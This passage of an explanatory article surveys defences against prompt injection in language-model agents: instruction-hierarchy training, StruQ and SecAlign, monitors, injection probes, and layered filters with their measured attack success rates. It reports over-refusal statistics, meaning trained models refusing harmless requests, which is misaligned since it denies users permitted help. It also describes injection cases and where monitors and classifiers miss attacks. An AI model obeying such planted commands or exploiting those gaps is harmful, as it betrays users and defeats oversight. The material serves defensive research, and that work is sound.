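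1. Start with a version of the email that contains only the meeting time, and record the correct answer, "Tuesday at ten".
2. Insert the supplier's order into the email.
3. Keep "Tuesday at ten" as the correct answer to the altered conversation.
4. Adjust the model to make that answer more probable.

The last step minimizes −log p(y | x), where x is the altered conversation and y is the correct answer. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11 as the model's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Nobody has to label the injected command as an attack, because the model learns from the answer it should give despite the command.

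Wallace and colleagues call this approach context ignorance. They applied it to existing web browsing examples and trained a second language model to write the insertions, rewarding it whenever it misled the original model.

The model must also be trained to follow lower-level instructions that agree with higher-level ones, or it would learn to ignore everything below the system message. The researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The correct answer was still a 20-line poem in Spanish.

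Tasks such as translation are simpler because the model shouldn't follow any instructions in the text. Wallace and colleagues generated correct answers for these tasks by temporarily adding a message that told the model to treat any instructions as part of the text. They threw out the cases where the injection still worked, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message.

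### Gains and over-refusals in the first experiment

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained similarly but without them. Robustness improved on every main test, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections in results from tools other than the browser. The two models had comparable scores on tests of general ability. Stating the priorities in the system message, without any training, was much less effective.

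The trained model also refused some harmless requests, much as over-defensive guardrail classifiers do. It did worse than the untrained copy on two of the tests for this, one using innocent questions about the system message and the other using permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues built these tests to be difficult and expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use, but they didn't measure that.

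OpenAI put the method into GPT-4o mini in July 2024. According to Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Johann Rehberger soon found that it made little difference to common injection techniques and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary". Wallace and colleagues had themselves written that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

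### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a version with only two levels, an instruction to obey and data to process. The application sends the two separately to a small program, which joins them using reserved tokens that mark where each part begins. The program first deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, repeating until none are left, so an outsider can't fake the boundary.

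This resembles the parameterized queries that prevent SQL injection, but it guarantees only that the boundary is marked. The language model still processes the data and has to learn not to follow instructions in it.

To teach this, Chen and colleagues left half of a public set of training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the data, and in the last quarter they also made the added text imitate the application's own format. They did not change examples without any data. The correct answer was always the response to the original instruction.

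Before training, the most successful handwritten attack on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters worked 96% of the time. Afterward, none worked more than 1% of the time, and the model's answers to ordinary requests were about as good as before. But attacks optimized using the model's gradients still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. StruQ makes the correct answer more probable, but a language model has so many possible answers that this does little to make one particular wrong answer less probable. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. In the supplier example, the preferred answer y_w is "Tuesday at ten" and the rejected answer y_l is a message giving the release date. The loss, known as direct preference optimization, is

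−log σ( β × [ log(p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x)) − log(p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x)) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability before this training began, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). At the start, p equals p₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of "Tuesday at ten" by 2 and lowers that of the message to the supplier by 40. The term in brackets is then 42, and the loss falls to about 0.015. Most of that improvement comes from pushing down the answer that obeys the attacker.

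The pairs take almost no work to make because the planted instruction comes from another example in the same public dataset, and the correct answer to that example becomes the rejected answer here. Training one 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on a single high-end GPU, or two hours on four.

The following table gives the success rate of the strongest computer-optimized attack on two small models:

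| Main model | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

In these tests, the attacker always tried to make the model print the same short phrase, and the planted instruction was always at the end of the data, as in training. On a broader benchmark with about 9,100 different planted tasks, a simple handwritten attack succeeded against the Llama model 6.5% of the time when the instruction was at the end of the data and 11.0% when it was at the start. Without a defense, the rates were 64.0% and 54.7%.

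SecAlign also improved the handling of commands that the model should treat as data. Chen and colleagues told the Llama model to rewrite sentences more clearly, then gave it sentences that were themselves instructions. In 50 cases they read by hand, the original model correctly rewrote the instruction 16% of the time, and the SecAlign model did so 52% of the time.

SecAlign needs a clear division between instructions and data, which an agent's long history of messages and tool results may not provide. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a complete solution and suggest combining it with detectors such as Prompt Guard. Their caution was justified, since SecAlign's larger successor, Meta SecAlign, later did badly against adaptive attacks.

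*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to five levels, with a loss that weights violations by how serious they are. A tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules, for example, is a worse violation than a conflict between two sources near the bottom of the hierarchy.

### IH-Challenge: grading by program

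OpenAI returned to the subject on 10 March 2026, when it announced a public training dataset in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues describe how they built the dataset and used it to train GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

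They define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and C₁, C₂, … the sets of responses that the system, developer, user and tool messages allow, in that order. At each level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the supplier example, the system message rules out every response that discloses the release date to an outsider. The user's question narrows the rest to responses that give the meeting time. None of these sends the date to the supplier, so the model should ignore the instruction in the email.

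Taken literally, this procedure would have the model follow some injected commands. If the email had asked for the word "pineapple" at the end of the answer, a response could satisfy the system, the user and the email, so under the procedure the model should add the word. Prompt Guard 2 missed this kind of harmless-sounding command in Biswas's experiment. Wallace and colleagues solved the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result. A broader definition of conflict would also solve it, if it required the model to stay within what higher-ranking sources had authorized.

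Guo and colleagues wanted training to reward only correct handling of conflicts between instructions. They kept the tasks easy because a model may fail a difficult task for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy. They also wanted to avoid grading with a language model, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. In one example, the system message required a one-word answer in lower case and a lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter. The trained model correctly answered "positive", but a language-model judge marked the attack as successful.

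A short Python program can check that answer without error. The requirement limits the dataset to rules that code can test, and excludes jailbreaks, where people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. There are four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| One rule | Answer only in JSON, a structured data format |
| Two to six rules at once | Use JSON, include the word "kiwi" and keep a PIN secret |
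| Answer that depends on the input | Find the last city named in a message and print it in a fixed format |
| Harmless request that looks forbidden | Make up a PIN for testing while keeping the real one secret |

Tasks of the last kind count a refusal as a failure, because a program that only checked for a secret PIN would give full marks to a model that refused every request.

A language model wrote each task's high-priority instruction, grading program, and sample answers that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept the task only if the program graded the samples correctly, then reviewed the tasks by hand. The low-priority message stayed blank until training. During training, an attacker model without safety restrictions tried messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them using the grading program's results, within a fixed number of tries. The attacks therefore became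 harder as the model improved. Training also included some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, which helped the model keep its other abilities.

### Results for GPT-5-Mini-R

GPT-5-Mini-R is the trained model. In this table, a higher score is always better, and a high over-refusal score means that the model answered the harmless requests:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
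| Robustness, average of 16 tests | 0.841 | 0.941 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Over-refusal, IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Over-refusal, TensorTrust tasks | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |
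| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The perfect over-refusal score comes from tasks like those in training. On TensorTrust, a public dataset, the over-refusal score barely changed. The training therefore made the model more robust without making it refuse more, but it didn't help it handle unfamiliar harmless requests. Both chat quality scores fell, and a company might notice the drop across millions of conversations.

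The model was also better at following a safety policy in its system message. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7% in difficult conversations, and Guo and colleagues report that the model remained as helpful. When they left out the tasks that penalize refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the over-refusal score fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and helpfulness from 0.773 to 0.613. Choosing the mix of tasks is a little like setting a classifier's threshold, because more protection can make the model less useful to legitimate users.

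The evidence on prompt injection is weaker than the jump from 0.44 to 1.00 suggests. The jump comes from an internal test that outsiders can't examine, and the test's attacks didn't change in response to GPT-5-Mini-R. On the public test, CyberSecEval 2, the failure rate fell only from 12% to 9%.

Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the model adaptively on the kinds of tasks used in training. Those who broke a given combination of model and task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against GPT-5-Mini, averaging 33 attempts per assignment, and in 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, averaging 52. When a second copy of GPT-5-Mini-R checked each answer for violations, the attackers' success rate fell to 7.1%.

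These are good results against persistent attackers, but the tasks, such as extracting a PIN or breaking a formatting rule, are closer to direct injection than to a command hidden in a web page that an agent reads. When Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against a fixed copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker kept improving, though the extra check slowed its progress.

### Noticing, ranking and acting

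A wrong answer doesn't reveal why the model got the hierarchy wrong. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in reasoning traces, the working that some models write before answering. They distinguish three failures:

- Identification: the trace leaves out or misstates an instruction that matters.
- Resolution: the trace includes the relevant instructions but ranks them wrongly or misses the conflict.
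- Realization: the trace reaches the right decision, but the answer doesn't follow it.

Two NVIDIA researchers used test conversations in which a user's request conflicted with an earlier system rule, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the rule and the request. A language model classified each failure from the tested model's reasoning trace. The trace is imperfect evidence because it may not accurately reflect how the tested model reached its answer.

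Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked instructions wrongly when the conflicting messages were adjacent, but more often failed to mention the system rule at all when they were far apart. Gemma-4-31B-IT showed a similar shift but failed less often overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules were mostly failures of realization. One model's trace included the rule against revealing a secret code, but its answer contained the code.

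This resembles Dong and colleagues' finding that an agent could recognize an injection and still not defend itself. It also suggests that no single kind of extra training would help every model, since a model that already ranks its instructions correctly but still answers wrongly would not benefit from more training on ranking.

Kariyappa and Suh ran a small experiment in which the system message told Gemma to answer only in English and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right. They used this ability to build two fixes that require no training.

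The input monitor is a second run of the same model that checks the latest message for a conflict while the first run starts answering. If it finds a conflict, the system discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the draft answer for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The input monitor adds less delay, 17% at the median compared with 48%, but it can't catch a mistake that appears only in the answer.

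The output monitor reduced violations of formatting rules by 81–99%, depending on the model (86% for GPT-5.3). Against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times, the input monitor did better on GPT-5.3, reducing successful attacks by 45%, compared with 30% for the output monitor. The input monitor had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the main model usually failed despite a warning. The output monitor more often misclassified the bad answer as compliant.

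These monitors do much the same job as a classifier, and they make the same two kinds of error. This table shows the share of real conflicts each one caught and, after the slash, the share of harmless requests that drew an unnecessary warning:

| Model and type of rule | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, formatting | 99.6% / 0.2% | 97.6% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3, formatting | 99.4% / 2.4% | 96.7% / 0.0% |
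| Claude Sonnet 4.6, formatting | 98.2% / 12.2% | 88.7% / 13.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, safety | 96.1% / 0.1% | 94.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% / 0.1% | 90.9% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% / 0.4% | 73.5% / 20.8% |

The false warning figure slightly undercounts alarms on harmless requests, because a judge first excluded the alarms it considered defensible. A false warning also does less harm than a classifier's block, since the user still gets an answer. Gemma passed 98.4% of harmless tasks without a monitor and about 98% with either monitor.

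Most of this evidence concerns conflicts between system and user instructions. Kariyappa and Suh used AgentDojo to test injections in tool results, and both monitors cut the attack success rate against Gemma from 3.69% to zero. Without the monitors, the rates for GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were already 0.53% and zero, so there was almost nothing to improve.

### Compared with a text filter

A trained main model has context that a filter that reads text in isolation lacks, because it also receives the user's request and a label showing where each text came from. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an outsider's email asking when a company's next model will be released. A model can learn to report the question when the user wants a summary, but when the user wants a reply, to treat it as a request that conflicts with a system rule against sharing project details.

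A model's training determines how much of this advantage it keeps. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions in tool results, so it would probably also ignore a manager's memo that the user had asked it to carry out. They listed this as something to refine. The ranking also depends on how a text arrived, not who wrote it. Emails from a colleague and a stranger both count as tool results, and a hostile prompt that an employee pastes into the chat gets the same authority as any other user message.

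The main model is harder to update than a filter. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) rules out training for operators who use another company's model, because they can't fine-tune it. They have to wait for the provider to update it. To fix one missed attack, the provider has to change the model that does all the other work, then check that nothing else has become worse, as chat quality did for GPT-5-Mini-R.

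Hierarchy training also doesn't add a check outside the main model. The same model reads the attacker's text and determines whether to follow it, and if it follows an injected command, nothing in the training stops the resulting tool call. Even the monitors that Guo and colleagues and Kariyappa and Suh tested were copies of the model they were checking, so they may fail on some of the same inputs. A model that correctly ignores an injection may also not report it, which would leave the operator unaware of the attack.

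## Classifiers and instruction-hierarchy training tested side by side

A fair comparison needs the same attacks on the same agent, with and without each defense. The best evidence of this kind comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about their tests of a new model. Some give the attack success rate for the main model alone and with safeguards added.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports results with and without added safeguards for coding, computer use and web browsing. The results without safeguards reflect all of a model's training, and learning to rank instructions is at most one part of that. In the coding and computer-use tests, the added safeguard is a set of "prompt injection probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the probes work from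 the text or, like BASIS, from the main model's internal computations, but they serve the same purpose as a guardrail classifier.

### Probes in coding and computer use

The attacks came from Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. The table gives results for models using extended thinking, meaning that they reason in writing before they act. The last column is the reduction in successful attempts:

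| Main model | Attempts that succeeded, without → with probes | Scenarios with a success, without → with probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 | 68% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 | 71% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 | 9% |
| **Computer use** | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 | 28% |
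| Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 | 44% |

The probes removed about 70% of the remaining risk for three of the four models in coding, but only 28% to 54% in computer use. Some of these percentages are based on very few successful attacks. In computer use, for example, successful attacks on Opus 5 fell from 15 to 7 out of 2,800 attempts. Without extended thinking, its count rose from 11 to 12 when Anthropic turned the probes on, which Anthropic treats as noise. The rise from 8 to 11 scenarios for Mythos 5 is probably noise too, because flagging text shouldn't help the attacker.

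The probes look less effective if the attacker needs only one success. On Opus 4.8 in coding, they cut the number of successful attempts by about 70%, from about 560 to 170, but they cut the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once by only 35%, from 23 to 15.

The same figures give a rough comparison of adding probes and switching to a more resistant main model. Adding probes to Opus 4.8 reduced successful coding attacks by 70%. Switching to Opus 5 without probes reduced them by 92%, and doing both reduced them by 97%. In computer use, switching models alone also reduced successful attacks by 92%, while adding probes alone reduced them by 28%.

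This comparison somewhat favors the new model in coding, because Shade had refined its attacks on earlier models before trying them on the latest ones. Opus 5 also differs from Opus 4.8 in many ways besides its resistance to injection, so the improvement can't be credited to any particular kind of training. Anthropic doesn't report how often the probes flagged harmless tool results.

### Auto mode in the browser

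For web browsing, Anthropic tested auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so it checks both what enters the model's context and what the agent tries to do.

The test had 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, with attacks by professional testers. Anthropic chose environments where the agent would always encounter the attack, and a program checked whether each attack worked. The attacker had 10 attempts in each environment. These results are again for models using extended thinking:

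| Main model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments with a success, no safeguards → auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 → 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 → 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 → 0 |

Adding auto mode's safeguards to Opus 4.8 reduced successful attacks by 99.7%, while switching to Opus 5 without safeguards reduced them by 88%.

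However, this doesn't prove that detecting injections in text works better in a browser. Anthropic didn't test the probes and the tool-call classifier separately, and the probes' weaker results in the other tests suggest that the tool-call classifier may account for much of the browser result. It can stop an attack whose wording looks harmless if the resulting action looks dangerous.

By the 3/n rule, no successes in 129 environments is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar environments. The attacker also had far fewer attempts than in the coding test. Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, which always has at least the probes turned on, so the results without safeguards don't describe the product customers use.

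The safeguards also offset large differences between the main models. Without them, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5, but neither model failed once in auto mode. The older Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of only 5.9%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, which covers Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. Both cards give 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so they probably used the same test. If so, attacks succeeded about five times as often on Mythos 5 as on Mythos Preview, and upgrading would have reduced protection for a developer who relied only on the main model.

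The May card also gives a success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, or about 6 of 1,290 attempts, compared with one success in the later card. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards or used a stricter configuration. Neither change would have required retraining the main model, but the counts are too small to establish that either helped.

### Results for other models

An earlier Anthropic test gave much less encouraging results. In February 2026, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reports. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a relative reduction of only 27%.

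In a coding test, the same model resisted every attack without safeguards. In the coding test in the Opus 5 system card, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time. Opus 4.8 may have been more vulnerable, or the attacks may have been stronger. Developers keep changing their tests, so comparing results within one system card is safer than comparing them between cards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes the model as more resistant. These comparisons are between main models, so they don't measure what a classifier adds.

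The same is largely true of Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the model roughly matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. The improvement could still matter for screening, for which Anthropic recommends the older Haiku 4.5.

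According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports only a robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services.

Anthropic also compared its models with competitors on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without safeguards, but tested the others through public services that may have included some. A resistant model without safeguards can therefore do better than a less resistant model that may have had them. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the results don't show how much any safeguards in the other services helped.

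### When the same attacks fool both layers

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the main model would obey 10% of them if it received them all. An attack succeeds only if both defenses fail, so the combined rate is

share missed by the classifier × share of the missed attacks that the main model obeys

If the two fail independently, 10 attacks out of 1,000 succeed, or 1%.

If the classifier misses exactly the 100 attacks that the main model obeys, all 100 succeed. The combined attack success rate is 10%, the same as without the classifier, even though the classifier flagged the other 900. At the other extreme, if the main model ignores every attack the classifier misses, none succeed.

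Most cases probably fall in between. If the errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together, the combined rate here is

0.01 + 0.09r

A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to 3.7%, nearly four times the independent rate.

Two very different defenses can still have correlated errors because some attacks are harder for both. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks are obvious and 100 are subtle. Each defense fails on 2% of the obvious attacks and 82% of the subtle ones, which makes 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the expected number of successful attacks is

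900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 68

or 6.8%, almost all of them subtle. A developer who multiplied the two overall failure rates would have expected only 1%.

Experiments have given different results on whether detectors tend to miss the same attacks that fool the main model. Two of the small detectors that Biswas tested seemed to fail independently of the main model. The results in LLMail-Inject were better than independent failures would predict, partly because some of the undetected emails weren't real attacks. The results for PIShield, which was better at detecting attacks that failed anyway, were worse than independent failures would predict.

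Anthropic's coding results are mixed too. Probes cut the attack success rate to 30% of its level without them for Opus 4.8 and 32% for Opus 5, but only to 91% for Mythos 5. Between the two Opus models, the attacks that still worked on the more resistant one seem to have been no harder for the probes to catch. Anthropic expects the two parts of auto mode to fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking different things makes shared errors less likely but doesn't guarantee independence, and Anthropic would have to publish results for each part to show that they fail independently.

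An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for texts that defeat both defenses. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Combining layers usually increases false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, together they block 1.99%. If they always block the same texts, the total stays at 1%. The combined rate can't be lower than either filter's own rate, as long as their thresholds don't change and neither can release what the other has blocked.

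### Removing layers from a document-answering chatbot

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tests a text filter and an instruction hierarchy separately and together. The chatbot answers customers' questions by retrieving passages from a collection of 500 documents and adding them to the main model's prompt. It has three layers of defense:

- Input screening checks the customer's message for known phrases and scores it with a small fine-tuned classifier.
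- Source labels mark each part of the prompt as coming from the operator, a document or the customer. The system prompt tells the main model which source takes priority, and a scanner checks retrieved passages for known phrases.
- Output checking looks for leaked system prompts, harmful content and answers that depart from the chatbot's assigned role.

The hierarchy is set only by labels and instructions in the prompt, with no additional training. Wallace and colleagues found that stating priorities this way was much less effective than training, so this test probably underestimates what a trained model could do. The ranking is also unusual because, unlike OpenAI's, it places retrieved documents above the customer.

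The researchers tested every combination of layers with 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives their averages, along with the attack success rate to expect if each layer let through the same proportion of attacks in combination as it did alone:

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Expected if independent | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
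| None | 71.4% | – | 0.0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Source labels | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Output checking | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Input screening and source labels | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input screening and output checking | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and output checking | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

For example, input screening let through 62% (44.2/71.4) of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and source labels let through 73%. Together they should let through 45%, which would lower the attack success rate from 71.4% to 32.1%. The measured rate was almost the same.

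On its own, input screening prevented more attacks than source labels, but it also blocked about four times as many harmless queries. It could not catch 100 of the 284 attacks because it checks only the customer's message, and those attacks were in retrieved documents. Screening the documents with the same classifier might have helped, but the researchers used only a phrase scanner on them.

Removing only output checking from the full system raises the attack success rate by 20.2 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for removing only source labels and 11.1 for removing only input screening. The input classifier therefore adds the least to the other two layers, but removing it still roughly doubles the number of successful attacks.

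The full system reduced the attack success rate by 60.1 points, less than the 79.6 points obtained by adding the layers' separate reductions of 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. No combination could have matched that sum, because it is larger than the original success rate. A fairer claim would be that the three layers did better together than if they had acted independently, since the measured success rate of 11.3% is well below the 17.3% expected in that case.

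The false-positive rate is harder to explain because the full system blocked fewer harmless queries than input screening alone, even though each added layer can only block more. The researchers attribute the low rate to source labels, which leave fewer injections for the output checker to handle. But they measured false positives on harmless queries, which contained no injections to remove. The sources they describe also add up to 2,240 attacks before the split into training and test sets, while their table lists 2,840. These problems make the exact percentages doubtful. The attacks were also a fixed set that didn't adapt to the defenses.

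The researchers examined the 32 attacks that got past the full system. Twelve used new wording that input screening didn't recognize. Another eight were suggestions planted in documents, such as a comment, at the end of an FAQ answer, that recommended a different style of response. These didn't match the scanner's patterns, and the main model followed them despite the source labels and the instruction hierarchy.

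### Practical differences

A classifier adds computation for every text it screens. Instruction-hierarchy training is done in advance, but it can affect the main model's other abilities, as it affected chat quality in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

| | Guardrail classifier | Instruction-hierarchy training |
|---|---|---|
| Point of action | Before the main model processes the text | While the main model processes the text and chooses a response |
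| Information available | Usually the text alone | The conversation, with a label for the source of each part |
| Cost | A small amount of computation and delay for every text | A training run and possible loss of quality on other tasks |
| Effect of a false alarm | The application withholds harmless text or adds an unnecessary warning | The main model refuses or ignores a legitimate instruction |
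| Who can update it | The operator or the classifier's supplier | The main model's provider, or an operator able to fine-tune it |
| Typical failure | It misses harmless-sounding or unfamiliar wording | The main model obeys the planted instruction, sometimes after recognizing the conflict |
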